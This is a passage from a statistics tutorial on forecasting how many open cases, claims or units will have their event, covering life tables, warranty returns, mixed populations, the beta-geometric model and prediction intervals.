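Multiplying f by a cohort's original size is legitimate, but it ignores what has happened since. If the April cohort had started with 20 cases, the forecast would be 20 × 0.20 = 4 rulings in July. That figure is based on eight cases still being open, but ten are, and they should produce five rulings. *Event Prediction with the gestate Package* (Bell, 2023) describes clinical trial software that offers both kinds of forecast. The software conditions on events so far by multiplying the expected future events by the ratio of patients actually at risk to patients expected to be at risk. Bell recommends supplying the actual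 number because, if more patients have dropped out than expected, fewer remain who could have an event. A count at each elapsed wait would also show whether the missing patients were recent recruits or had been in the trial for years, which one ratio for the whole trial cannot show.

Using hazards from closed cases alone is also a mistake, because the life table showed that they are too high at every wait. They give a forecast of 6.6 + 9.8 + 11.7 + 7.1 = 35.2 rulings for July.

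| Method | July | August | September | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life table, divided by S_e | 24.2 | 26.2 | 22.8 | 73.2 |
| Life table, no division | 18.0 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 60.5 |
| Closed cases, with division | 35.2 | 31.0 | 21.6 | 87.7 |
| Closed cases, no division | 23.0 | 24.7 | 19.3 | 67.0 |

With closed-case hazards, the forecast is far too high in July and slightly too low by September, because by then too few cases are left to resolve. The last row, which combines both mistakes, is more troubling because one pushes the July count down and the other pushes it up, giving 23.0, close to the correct figure. If the tribunal then issued 24 rulings, the method would seem to work. Correcting only one of the mistakes would make the July forecast worse.

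### Warranty returns by cohort

In an example from ReliaWiki's *Warranty Data Analysis*, 1,500 units have each run for 200 hours without failing. The fitted Weibull curve (beta 3.2, eta 814 hours) puts the share of units still working at 0.9889 after 200 hours and 0.9599 after 300. The chance that a unit that has survived 200 hours fails in the next 100 is 1 − 0.9599 / 0.9889 = 0.0293, so the expected number of failures is 1,500 × 0.0293 = 44.0.

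Leaving out the division would change this forecast only to 43.5, because almost every unit lasts 200 hours and dividing by 0.9889 makes little difference. The division also matters little for the product with 9,920 survivors that Tian and colleagues discuss. They estimate that each survivor has a 0.00323 chance of failing in the next 12 months, which gives about 32 failures. An analyst who worked only on such reliable products could omit the division without noticing. Using the past average would be a much bigger mistake for that product, because it averaged 20 failures a year over four years but its hazard is rising.

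ReliaWiki also works through an example of forecasting October returns from three monthly shipments, using a Weibull curve with a beta of 2.49 and an eta of 6.70 months.

| Shipped in | Units shipped | Still working at end of September | Age in months | Chance of return in October | Expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 100 | 89 | 3 | 0.132 | 11.7 |
| July | 140 | 134 | 2 | 0.082 | 11.0 |
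| August | 150 | 146 | 1 | 0.040 | 5.8 |
| Total | 390 | 369 | | | 28.6 |

The June shipment is the smallest, but it has the most expected returns because its units are the oldest. That figure is also the least reliable. None of the units has completed its fourth month yet, so the 0.132 comes entirely from the curve. For the third month, the curve gives a hazard of 0.082, but the records show five returns from 94 units, or 0.053.

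ReliaWiki rounds the three results to 12, 11 and 6 before adding them, for a total of 29. This is harmless here, but rounding should come after the addition. On the tribunal's list, rounding each cohort first would change the total from 24.2 to 25. With 500 machines of different ages, each with a 5% chance of failing, rounding each machine's 0.05 expected failures to zero would give a total of zero instead of 25.

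### Cases that have not arrived yet

A forecast of all the tribunal's rulings also has to include new cases, which enter the calculation with e = 0 on the day their clocks start. Suppose 20 new cases will start on 1 August and another 20 on 1 September.

| | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases open on 1 July | 24.2 | 26.2 | 22.8 |
| 20 cases starting 1 August | | 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 | 20 × 0.20 = 4.0 |
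| 20 cases starting 1 September | | | 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 |
| Total | 24.2 | 28.2 | 28.8 |

The tribunal starts with 100 cases, receives 40 and expects about 81 rulings, so its backlog should be about 59 cases at the end of September. New cases account for only a fifth of September's rulings, but their share grows quickly. Since 95% of cases resolve within six months, nearly all the rulings in the following spring will be in cases not yet filed.

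Forecasting software often handles new cases the same way, by adding rows. In ReliaSoft's *Example of a Times-to-Failure Warranty Analysis*, a manufacturer plans to ship more units in the ninth and tenth months, and the expected returns from those units start in the tenth month.

A forecaster who doesn't know how many cases will arrive can use the expected number in place of the 20. How to estimate it depends on the setting. Bell treats future recruitment to a trial as known, reasoning that most patients have usually joined by the time anyone forecasts events, and that organisers step up their efforts when recruitment falls behind. Hospitals in an epidemic can't control admissions in this way. In *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 bed occupancy in wards and Intensive Care Units*, Baas, Dijkstra and colleagues (2021) fitted an S-shaped growth curve to each hospital's admissions and used it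 to predict the next few days' arrivals. For patients already in hospital, they estimated a Kaplan–Meier table in whole days and conditioned it on each patient's stay so far. Planners also wanted to know the highest number of beds they would need at any point over several days. Expected daily counts alone can't provide this, so the program simulated 1,000 possible futures, including transfers between the ward and intensive care. Four Dutch hospitals were using it during the country's second wave.

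In *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*, King, Farrington and colleagues (2022) forecast how many emergency patients at a UK teaching hospital would be admitted within the next four or eight hours. Many emergency patients go home, so the system first estimates each patient's chance of ever being admitted. It then uses a survival curve to estimate the chance of admission within the window, given how long the patient has already been there. A separate estimate covers patients who have yet to arrive. Over 97 test days, the eight-hour forecasts made at 4 p.m. were off by an average of 4.0 admissions, compared with 6.5 for a six-week rolling average. The system also used test results and other medical data, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from using the elapsed wait.

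### Cases partway through a period

In the formula, e must be a whole number, so the claims office starts every claim's clock on the first of a month. A claim that settles before its clock starts never enters the life table, so the office has to count such claims separately.

The forecast goes wrong if the life table measures waits from exact filing dates while the forecaster rounds the open cases' waits down. Suppose every case on the smaller tribunal's list had waited half a month longer than its e. If rulings come evenly through each month, the survival share halfway through a month is the average of the shares at its two ends. For a case that has waited two and a half months, that average is 0.55, and a month later it is 0.30, so the chance of a ruling in the next month is 1 − 0.30 / 0.55 = 0.45. Doing this for all 100 cases gives 29.8 expected rulings, compared with 24.2 when the forecaster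 rounds down and 36.7 when rounding up. Shorter periods would reduce these differences.

A forecast need not start on the first of the month. In another ReliaWiki example, the records end on 14 September and the first forecast month starts on 15 September, so the forecaster has to calculate each unit's age as of that date.

Some waits are measured in use instead of time. Car parts often wear out with mileage, but a manufacturer usually learns a car's mileage only when the car comes in for repair. ReliaWiki describes assigning every working car an average figure, such as 12,000 miles a year, so that a six-month-old car has an elapsed wait of 6,000 miles. A distribution of mileages is more realistic, according to ReliaWiki, because some owners drive much more than others. The forecast period also has to be in units of use. For the aircraft bearing cages, Tian and colleagues converted "the next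 year" into the next 300 hours of service for each aircraft.

### How long one case has left

A person waiting for a ruling cares more about one case than about the total. Adding the probabilities along a case's row of the forecast, up to a given month, gives the chance that the case will have its ruling by then. The **median remaining wait** is the time until that chance reaches one half.

| Elapsed wait, e | Ruling within 1 month | Within 2 months | Within 3 months | Month in which the chance reaches one half |
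|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Third |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.78 | Second |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.86 | Second |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | First |

The survival shares alone are enough to find the median remaining wait. For a case with e = 2, S_2 is 0.70, and half of that is 0.35. The survival share is 0.40 after three months and 0.20 after four, so it falls below 0.35 during the fourth month of waiting, which is the second month from now. The median has an advantage over the mean here because the mean depends on how long the slowest 5% of cases take, and the tribunal has no records of that.

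The median wait for a new case falls in the third month, but a case that has already waited three months has an even chance of waiting more than another month. Subtracting the time already waited from the median for a new case would wrongly imply that this case should already have its ruling.

Hong and colleagues used the same conditional distribution to put a 90% interval around the remaining life of each transformer. For units that were already old compared with others of their design, the interval began almost at their current age, which meant they could fail very soon. As the team was finishing its work, it learned that one of these transformers had just failed. A single failure is weak evidence that the intervals were right, but they can still help power companies choose which transformers to monitor. Companies sometimes fit high-risk transformers with equipment that continuously checks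 the insulating oil for signs of a fault. This equipment typically costs less than 1% of the price of a transformer, which is still too much to install it on every unit in a large fleet.

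## What the calculation assumes, and what happens when cases differ

The smaller tribunal's forecast of 24.2 rulings in July depends on four assumptions.

- Open cases resolve at the same rate as past cases did after the same wait. Every hazard in the forecast comes from past cases, so the hazards stop fitting if the tribunal starts to receive harder cases. They also stop fitting if the hazard changes with the date, as a later section shows for mathematical conjectures.
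- The elapsed wait is the only thing the forecaster uses. All 20 cases with e = 2 get the same July probability of 0.429, even if a clerk could pick out three simple ones among them. The total is still right if the 20 are a typical sample of the cases that reach that wait.
- Censoring says nothing about when the event would have come. When a past case drops out of view, the life table relies on the cases still in view to show what would have happened to it.
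- The list of open cases is complete and current. The forecast multiplies each hazard by a number of open cases, so an error in that number goes straight into the result.

### Why the cases need not be independent

The calculation doesn't assume that cases are independent. Rulings often come in bunches, but expected counts still add up. To see why, let X_i be 1 if case i gets its ruling in July and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_i be the probability that it does. The expected value of X_i is 1 × p_i + 0 × (1 − p_i), which is p_i.

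For two cases, the expected count is the sum, over all four possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the number of rulings in it:

E[X_1 + X_2] = Σ P(x_1, x_2) × (x_1 + x_2) = Σ P(x_1, x_2) × x_1 + Σ P(x_1, x_2) × x_2 = p_1 + p_2

The middle step only multiplies out a bracket, so it holds for any joint probabilities P. Adding cases one at a time extends the result, called **linearity of expectation**, to the whole list. The table shows it for two cases that each have a 50% chance of a ruling.

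| How the two cases are related | No rulings | One ruling | Two rulings | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| One judge decides both or neither | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| They compete for a single hearing slot | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |

The expected count is 1 in every row, and only the spread around it changes.

### Keeping the list current

Open cases can leave a list for reasons unrelated to the event being forecast. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker, 2020) forecasts hard-drive failures at Backblaze, a cloud-storage company that often retires working drives to make room for larger ones. More than 4,000 drives of one model were running in the first week of the forecast, but fewer than 500 were running in the twenty-sixth. Multiplying that week's hazard by the original 4,000 would have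 overstated the expected failures at least eightfold.

Lewis-Beck and colleagues avoided this by forecasting one week at a time and removing the missing drives from the list each week. That is a fair test of the hazards, but someone who has to order spare drives six months ahead doesn't know which drives the company will retire, so they need a second hazard for retirement, like the tribunal's hazard for withdrawals.

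Clerical errors can also build up on a list. Suppose the larger tribunal opens 100 cases a month and its clerks fail to record one closure in every hundred. After five years, the list includes nearly 60 cases that closed long ago. If the hazard stays at 0.5 after the sixth month, only about ten cases that have waited that long are actually open. Most of the oldest cases on the list are therefore errors, and the forecast includes rulings next month for about half of them.

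### Why a mixed population has a falling hazard

Suppose half of an office's new cases are fast, with a hazard of 0.5 in every month, and half are slow, with a hazard of 0.1 in every month. No case becomes more or less likely to resolve as it waits. The table follows 1,000 of these new cases.

| Month of waiting | Fast cases open at start | Slow cases open at start | Share fast | Events during month | Pooled hazard |
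|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 250 + 50 = 300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 250 | 450 | 36% | 125 + 45 = 170 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 125 | 405 | 24% | 62.5 + 40.5 = 103 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 364.5 | 15% | 31.3 + 36.5 = 67.7 | 0.159 |

The pooled hazard falls by almost half in four months because the fast cases leave first. After two months without the event, only 23.6% of the open cases are fast. The pooled hazard is the average of the two hazards, weighted by each group's share of the open cases, so in the third month it is 0.236 × 0.5 + 0.764 × 0.1 = 0.194. Eventually almost every open case is slow, and the pooled hazard approaches 0.1.

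In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted in 2000), Proschan found this pattern in the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet aircraft. Each aircraft had a constant hazard, but the level differed between aircraft. So when he pooled the times between failures, the hazard seemed to fall, as if a system became less likely to break down after running for a long time.

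Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, showed that the same sorting can produce many other patterns. For example, the rate at which released prisoners reoffend declines with time since release. Each person may be gradually settling down, but the same decline would appear if some had reformed, others had not, and nobody's hazard changed.

Sorting can even hide a rising hazard. In another of their examples, 95% of a population has a steadily rising hazard and the other 5% is immune. The pooled hazard rises at first and then falls, as divorce rates do over the length of a marriage. In this example, the vulnerable marriages become more likely to end the longer they last, but someone who saw only the pooled curve might conclude that marriages are most fragile after a few years.

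### Correct totals, wrong individuals

People who learn about this effect sometimes conclude that pooled hazards are useless for forecasting. They aren't, as long as the mix of new cases stays the same. If the office receives 100 cases a month, half of them fast, its list will have 100 new cases, 70 with e = 1 and 53 with e = 2 (ignoring older ones). The pooled hazards give

100 × 0.30 + 70 × 0.243 + 53 × 0.194 = 57.3 events

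Counting the types separately also gives 57.3 (87.5 fast cases × 0.5 + 135.5 slow cases × 0.1). The pooled table already accounts for the sorting, because the past cases went through the same sorting.

The pooled figure is the wrong one to use when someone can tell fast cases from slow ones. At e = 2, a fast case has a 50% chance of resolving next month and a slow one has a 10% chance, so the pooled 19% is wrong for both. If the manager gave one team 40 slow cases with e = 2, the forecast from the pooled table would be 7.8 events, when the expected number is 4.

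A change in intake is more dangerous, because the manager may not notice it. Suppose only 20% of this month's new cases are fast. The pooled table still forecasts 30 events among 100 new cases, but the expected number is 20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.1 = 18. The older cohorts behave as before, so the forecast for the whole list is also 12 too high, at 57.3 instead of 45.3. The error continues next month, when about 82 of the new cases will still be open and the table will forecast 19.9 events among them instead of the expected 12.2.

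The mix among the open cases can also change even when intake has not. If the office works overtime for a month and raises the hazard of fast cases from 0.5 to 0.8, it will close 45 of its 100 new cases instead of 30. Of the 55 left, only 10 are fast. When the overtime ends, every case returns to its usual hazard, but the pooled table forecasts 13.4 closures among those 55 cases, while the expected number is 9.5. Vaupel and Yashin describe the opposite effect, in which better medical care for the young raises the death rate of the old because more frail people live long enough to die later. Anyone looking only at the death rates would think that care for the old had got worse.

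Censoring can also bias the forecast if slow cases are lost from the records more often than fast ones. Suppose a third of the slow cases drop out of the past records after their first month, perhaps because the parties stop answering letters, while the current list still includes such cases. Of every 100 past cases, 25 fast and 30 slow ones are then at risk in the second month, and the life table gives a hazard of 15.5 / 55 = 0.28 instead of 0.243. For 70 open cases, the forecast is then 19.7 events when 17 are expected.

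### The beta-geometric model

Real cases rarely come in exactly two types. The **beta-geometric model** still gives each case a constant hazard p, but lets p take any value between 0 and 1. It assumes that the values of p among new cases follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves in which the relative frequency of p is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The average hazard of new cases is a / (a + b). For a given average, cases differ more when a + b is smaller.

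A case with hazard p gets through n periods without the event with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the mix among the cases still open, multiply the original frequencies by that probability, which gives p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−1). This is another beta distribution, with b + n in place of b, so its average is

hazard after n periods without the event = a / (a + b + n)

Two constants are therefore enough to calculate the hazard for any future period, however far beyond the records. According to *"How to Project Customer Retention" Revisited* (Fader, Hardie and colleagues, 2018), Pielou derived the model in 1962 for runs of plant species, and Potter and Parker first applied it to waiting times in 1964, in a study of how many menstrual cycles women take to conceive.

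If a and b are both 1, the beta distribution is flat, meaning that every hazard from 0 to 1 is equally common among new cases. The formula becomes

1 / (n + 2)

This is a special case of Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at (s + 1) / (n + 2) after s successes in n trials. Here s is zero because the event has not happened yet. Multiplying the chances of getting through each period gives 1 / (n + 1) as the share of cases still open after n periods, so a case that has waited n periods has an even chance of waiting at least n + 1 more.

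Laplace's rule can be used without any past cases, but its answer depends on the choice of period. Suppose something has not happened for a year. If we count in years, n is 1 and the chance that it happens in the coming year is 1/3. If we count in months, n is 12 and the chance for the same year is 1 − 13/25, or 48%. The flat distribution puts the average hazard of a new case at one half per period, whether the period is a month or a year, which cannot be right for both. A forecaster with even a few past cases should use them to estimate a and b.

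### Customers who cancel

In *How to Project Customer Retention*, Fader and Hardie (2007) applied the model to a subscription business, where the event is a customer's cancellation. They had 12 years of renewal records for two groups of customers, Regular and High End. They fitted the model to the first seven years and used it to forecast the other five. The fitted constants were about a = 0.70 and b = 1.18 for Regular customers, and a = 0.67 and b = 3.81 for High End ones. The table compares the formula's hazards with the actual ones.

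| Year | Regular, formula | Regular, actual | High End, formula | High End, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.369 | 0.149 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.244 | 0.258 | 0.122 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.181 | 0.184 | 0.103 | 0.121 |
| 7 | 0.089 | 0.080 | 0.064 | 0.050 |
| 12 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.037 |

The forecasts of how many customers would remain after 12 years were off by 2% for the Regular group and 4% for the High End group. Ordinary curve-fitting did far worse. A quadratic curve fitted the first seven years of High End data almost perfectly, but its forecast for year 12 was 92% too high. It also implied that the number of remaining customers would start to rise. A straight line was 81% too low, and an exponential curve was 30% too low.

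In the beta-geometric model, the cancellation rate falls because the customers most likely to cancel tend to leave first. Each customer's loyalty stays constant, whereas marketers usually explain the fall by saying that customers grow more loyal. A good fit doesn't prove the model's explanation, because other combinations of this sorting and individual change can produce much the same curve.

The High End group gives a reason for doubt, because its actual hazard rose in the second year before it fell, and a beta-geometric hazard can never rise. In 2018, Fader and colleagues refitted the model to only the first four renewals in the same records. It still worked for the Regular group, but for the High End group it implied that 31% of customers would remain after 12 years, when 39% did.

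Fader and colleagues then extended the model so that each customer's own hazard could rise or fall over time. This barely improved the fit for the Regular group. For the High End group, the best fit had every customer becoming more likely to cancel over time, the opposite of growing loyalty. The pooled hazard still fell because the customers most likely to cancel tended to leave earlier, which outweighed the rise in each customer's hazard. They also tried giving all customers the same hazard and letting it change over time, but this version fitted both groups worse than the original beta-geometric model.

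The choice of mix matters most at long waits. The office with fast and slow cases has pooled hazards of 0.300 and 0.243 in its first two months, and a beta-geometric model with a = 1.275 and b = 2.975 has the same two hazards. By the twenty-first month, the office's hazard is 0.10 and the model's is 0.05, so the model would forecast half as many events among the oldest cases.

A single cohort is enough to estimate a and b, but most offices have several. Fader and Hardie's *Fitting the sBG Model to Multi-Cohort Data* (2007) covers that situation. Combining cohorts makes sense only if they all started with a similar mix of cases.

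### Tables by type, and what they cost

If the office can tell which type each case is, the simplest remedy is to make a separate life table for each type. The office then multiplies the 20 fast cases by 0.5 and the 80 slow ones by 0.1, and gets the correct total of 18.

Separate tables need much more data. In the larger tribunal's life table, the hazard for month four comes from 120 cases and has a standard error of 0.046. If those cases divided equally into four types, each type would have 30 cases and a standard error of 0.091. Fast types also have few cases left in later months. Of the 1,000 mixed cases, only about 31 fast ones are still open after four months, but because so few last that long, the forecast rarely needs hazards for them.

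A simpler option is to treat the type as a **covariate**, a recorded characteristic that shifts the hazard. In a **proportional hazards** model, all cases share one hazard curve, and each characteristic multiplies it by a fixed factor. The forecaster estimates only one extra number per characteristic, but must assume that the factor is the same however long a case has waited. This assumption holds for the office, where the hazard of a fast case is always five times that of a slow one.

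Lewis-Beck and colleagues applied a proportional hazards model to warranty returns for 63,132 units of a product sold in the United States and Canada, with country and calendar month as covariates. They compared it with a model in which each unit accumulates damage faster in some months than in others, so that its whole history matters. In the largest group of states and provinces, the proportional hazards model's 95% intervals contained 19 of 24 actual monthly counts, and the damage model's contained 15. Accurate 95% intervals would have contained about 23, so country and month did not account for everything that affected returns that year.

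A covariate is useful only if the forecaster knows its value for the open cases. Usage, such as a car's mileage, is often unknown for these cases. Hong and Meeker (2010), in *Warranty Prediction Based on Auxiliary Use-rate Information*, had usage records for a product's network-connected units, including those still working. They forecast failures of these units from cycles of use instead of weeks in service, and needed a separate method for the unconnected units.

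### Heat and the Firestone tyres

From at least 1993, treads separated from some of the Firestone tyres fitted to Ford Explorers, causing many fatal crashes. Ford received the first foreign complaints in July 1997, according to the *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. These complaints came from Saudi Arabia and other Middle Eastern countries where temperatures are often very high. Complaints from Malaysia, Thailand and Venezuela followed.

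When Ford asked about the same tyres in the United States in March 1999, Firestone replied that the return rate there was "extremely low". But a national rate averages over hot and cool states, and most of the American failures were in the south. A forecast based on that average would have been too low for the southern states and too high for the rest. That autumn, Ford and Firestone began collecting tyres from four cities in the south-west, 243 in all. Firestone cut open only seven of them, and six had begun to separate inside.

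In Just Auto's *Firestone announced on Friday the completion of Dr. Sanjay Govindjee's analysis*, Firestone's outside expert lists climate as one of several factors in the tyre failures, along with the tyre's design, manufacturing differences at one plant and how people used the tyres. NHTSA also found fewer failures on Ford's Ranger pickups than on Explorers, which carried heavier loads on tyres with a lower recommended pressure. A forecast with climate as its only covariate would have missed these differences.

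Time in service mattered as well. Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres in August 2000 but left out similar, newer ones, which had fewer failures. NHTSA pointed out that treads usually separated only after several years, so the newer tyres had not had time to fail. After the same length of service, tyres from two of the plants left out of the recall were failing much as the recalled ones had.

NHTSA was more cautious about tyres made from May 1998 onwards, after Firestone had thickened and improved a strip of rubber meant to stop the cracks. Failures were rare before the third year of use, so in 2001 nobody could tell from road experience whether the change had worked. The older tyres' failure rates at each age might not have applied to the new tyres, and NHTSA left the new tyres out of its defect decision.

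### Borrowing from similar groups

When each type has too few cases for its own table, a **hierarchical model** is a compromise between separate tables and one pooled table. It gives each type its own hazard but assumes that these hazards come from a common distribution. A type's estimate is then close to the average if it has little data, and roughly what its own cases would give if it has plenty.

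The beta distribution gives a simple version. Suppose the hazards in a tribunal's regions average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between regions. A beta distribution with a = 6 and b = 14 has that average and spread. The estimate for a region is then

(a + events) / (a + b + cases at risk)

A region with two rulings among four cases gets an estimate of 8/24 = 0.33 instead of 0.50. A region with 100 rulings among 200 cases gets 106/220 = 0.48, because its own record determines most of the estimate. When there are no events in n periods, the formula is the same as the beta-geometric one.

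Lewis-Beck and colleagues used a hierarchical model for steam-generator tubes at three nuclear plants, where 11 of 300 tubes had cracked. Earlier analysts of similar data had pooled the plants and assumed a known Weibull beta, the same at every plant. The hierarchical model let each plant have its own beta and time scale.

With so few failures, the forecast still depended heavily on the analysts' starting assumptions. They ran the model once with only vague limits on the shape of the hazard, and once with the engineers' knowledge that tubes wear out. The second run forecast more cracks, and the gap grew with each year ahead. A generator can usually lose 5% to 10% of its tubes before the plant has to take it out of service. Under the wear-out assumption, even the low end of the forecast first passed 10% in year ten.

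### Updating on later measurements

So far, each case's characteristics have been fixed at the start, but new information can appear while a case waits. A court may set a hearing date for a lawsuit, or a patient's test scores may begin to drop. Carvisiglia, Ranciati and Signorelli (2026), in *Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times*, use such later measurements to predict when a person will be diagnosed with dementia.

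One method starts from a chosen elapsed wait, called a **landmark**, and uses only past cases that were still open and under observation at that point. It summarises each patient's repeated measurements up to the landmark by their level and trend, then uses these summaries as covariates to forecast the remaining wait. Two patients with the same elapsed wait can therefore get different forecasts if one is stable and the other is declining.

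Carvisiglia and colleagues found that a range of dates read off the fitted survival curve was often unreliable, because it treats the curve as exactly right. They correct the range by refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data and checking where the actual event times fall. The correction assumes that censoring is unrelated to the patients' characteristics. This assumption would fail if people whose memory was getting worse were more likely to miss appointments.

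The method predicts dates for individual cases, but the same updated probabilities can be added up over a list of cases. The supply of past cases with comparable measurements limits the method, and this supply shrinks as the landmark gets later. For a case that has waited three months, the larger tribunal could use only 120 of its 600 past cases.

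## Prediction intervals for the number of events

The smaller tribunal expects 24.2 rulings in July, but its manager also needs to know whether 18 or 35 would be surprising. A **prediction interval** is a range that should contain the actual count with a stated probability, usually 95%. Its width depends on chance in the individual cases, errors in the estimated hazards, and anything that speeds up or slows down many cases at once.

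### Known hazards and independent cases

Suppose for now that the tribunal knows its hazards exactly and that its cases are independent. Each open case is then a yes-or-no trial with its own probability p, and the number of rulings follows a **Poisson-binomial distribution**. The mean is the sum of the p's, as before, and the variance is the sum of p(1 − p).

| Elapsed wait, e | Open cases | p for July | Expected rulings | Variance |
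|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.100 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.222 | 6.67 | 5.19 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.429 | 8.57 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| Total | 100 | | 24.2 | 16.2 |

The standard deviation is the square root of 16.2, or 4.0. The range within two standard deviations of the mean is 16 to 32 rulings, which contains the count about 96% of the time, so 35 rulings would be surprising but 18 would not. The most likely count has only about a 10% chance of occurring.

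Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, write the chance of exactly k events as a sum over every possible set of k cases. For 24 rulings among 100 cases, there are about 8 × 10²² such sets, so nobody calculates it that way. It is much quicker to add the cases one at a time. If P(k) is the chance of k rulings so far, then after adding a case with probability p,

new P(k) = (1 − p) × P(k) + p × P(k − 1)

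If one case has a 10% chance of a ruling and another, independent of the first, has a 50% chance, there is a 45% chance of no rulings, a 50% chance of one and a 5% chance of two. A spreadsheet can do the same calculation for 100 cases.

Escobar and Meeker (1999), in *Statistical Prediction Based on Censored Life Data*, suggest two shortcuts: a Poisson distribution when every probability is small, and a normal curve when each group of cases has more than five expected events and more than five expected non-events. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so for the tribunal it would give a standard deviation of 4.9 instead of 4.0. For a product with a 0.3% chance of failure per unit, the difference is negligible.

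Giving all 100 cases the average probability, 24.2%, and using an ordinary binomial distribution produces a standard deviation of 4.3, which is slightly too large. Tang and Tang explain that a count with a given mean varies most when all the probabilities are equal. At the other extreme, if half the cases were certain to resolve and the other half certain not to, the count would not vary at all.

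Knowing each case's type narrows the interval. In the office whose fast cases have a hazard of 0.5 and whose slow cases have a hazard of 0.1, suppose a clerk can identify 50 of 100 new cases as fast and the other 50 as slow. The standard deviation of next month's count is then 4.1. If each case is equally likely to be fast or slow and nobody can tell which, it is 4.6, because the number of fast cases is also uncertain. The expected count is 30 either way.

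An interval for several months needs a separate calculation, because a case that gets its ruling in July can't get another in August. A high July count therefore makes a lower August count more likely. The variance for the whole period is the sum of p(1 − p) over the open cases, where p is a case's chance of a ruling at any time in the period. The tribunal expects 73.2 rulings from July to September, with a standard deviation of 4.3, hardly more than for July alone. Adding the three monthly variances gives a standard deviation of 7.2, which is too high.

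### Why the plug-in interval is too narrow

In practice the tribunal has only estimates of its hazards. The easiest way to get an interval is to put the estimates into the formulas above as if they were exact, which produces a **plug-in interval**. This ignores the error in the estimates. Tian and colleagues proved that when the forecast is for the same group of cases that supplied the data, the plug-in interval contains the actual count less often than it should, however large the group.

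On 1 July, the larger tribunal has 235 open cases, five of which have already waited longer than its life table covers. For the other 230, the table gives 85 expected rulings in July, with a standard deviation of 7.1 from chance in individual cases. Errors in the estimated hazards add to this uncertainty. For example, the second-month hazard has a standard error of 0.020 and applies to 90 open cases, so it could easily put the forecast off by 1.8 rulings. Together, the errors in all five hazards give a standard deviation of 4.0.

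Now suppose the tribunal had opened ten or a hundred times as many cases each month.

| Cases opened per month | Expected July rulings | SD from luck | SD from hazard errors | Combined SD | How often a 95% plug-in interval is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 22.4 | 12.5 | 25.7 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 8,500 | 70.9 | 39.7 | 81.2 | 91% |

With more past cases, the hazards become more accurate. But the tribunal also multiplies them by more open cases, and the luck in a larger count becomes smaller relative to its size. The two kinds of error therefore stay in the same proportion. In algebra, if Y of N open cases have their event and p̂ is the estimate of p, then

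Y/N − p̂ = (Y/N − p) + (p − p̂)

The first bracket is chance variation and the second is estimation error. If N is a fixed share of all n cases in the data, both brackets shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so neither becomes negligible relative to the other.

How far the coverage falls depends on v, the ratio of the variance from estimation error to the variance from luck. For the larger tribunal, v is 0.31. In large samples, the coverage of a 95% plug-in interval is the probability that a standard normal variable falls within 1.96/√(1 + v) of zero. That probability is 83% if v is 1 and 67% if v is 3.

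A value of v near 1 is ordinary. It can arise, for example, when a manufacturer sells a batch of machines with a low, constant hazard and uses the first year's failures to predict the second year's. The two counts have about the same random variation, and all of the variation in the first count carries over into the forecast.

The theorem doesn't apply if the past cases far outnumber the open ones. The smaller tribunal estimates its hazards from 600 past cases and has only 100 open cases. Errors in the estimated hazards contribute a standard deviation of 1.1 rulings, which raises the total standard deviation only from 4.0 to 4.2, and a 95% plug-in interval contains the actual number of rulings 94% of the time. An office with far more past cases than open ones can use the plug-in interval, provided that the past cases are still representative of current ones.

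### The direct bootstrap

Tian and colleagues recommend the **direct bootstrap** as a remedy. A bootstrap uses simulated data to find out how much an estimate would have varied if chance had produced different data. The steps below apply it to Product A, which had 80 failures among 10,000 units.

1. Fit a waiting-time distribution to the real data. For Product A, this is a Weibull curve with a beta of 1.52 and an eta of 1,152 months.
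2. Simulate a new set of data from that curve, with the same number of cases and the same periods of observation. Here that means 10,000 units followed for 48 months.
3. Fit the curve again to the simulated data. The new beta and eta will differ from the originals by roughly as much as the originals might differ from the truth.
4. Use the new curve to recalculate the probability for each case that is really open, and work out the distribution of the count from those probabilities.
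5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times, average all the distributions, and read the bounds off the average.

Averaging over the refitted curves widens the interval because their forecasts differ. If one curve implies about 25 failures and another about 40, the average distribution covers both.

Step 4 must use the real open cases every time, because the simulation is needed only to show how uncertain the curve is. A simulated data set might end with 9,905 or 9,940 working units, but the manufacturer knows that it has 9,920.

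Some software skips the refitting. According to *Computations for Prediction Intervals* (2026), part of its documentation, the commercial statistics package JMP draws new parameters from a normal distribution around the original estimates, then simulates counts from them. This is faster, but it relies on the estimates being approximately normal, which they may not be when there are only a handful of events.

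### Resampling a life table

The tribunal can use the same steps with its table of hazards, but instead of simulating from a fitted curve, it draws 600 records at random from its 600 past cases. It puts each record back before drawing the next, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. Each record must keep both its waiting time and whether it ended in a ruling, so an April case that is still open stays censored after three months. *Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* (2024) resamples whole records in this way, although it does so to predict individual waiting times. The tribunal then builds a new life table from each sample and applies it to its current open cases.

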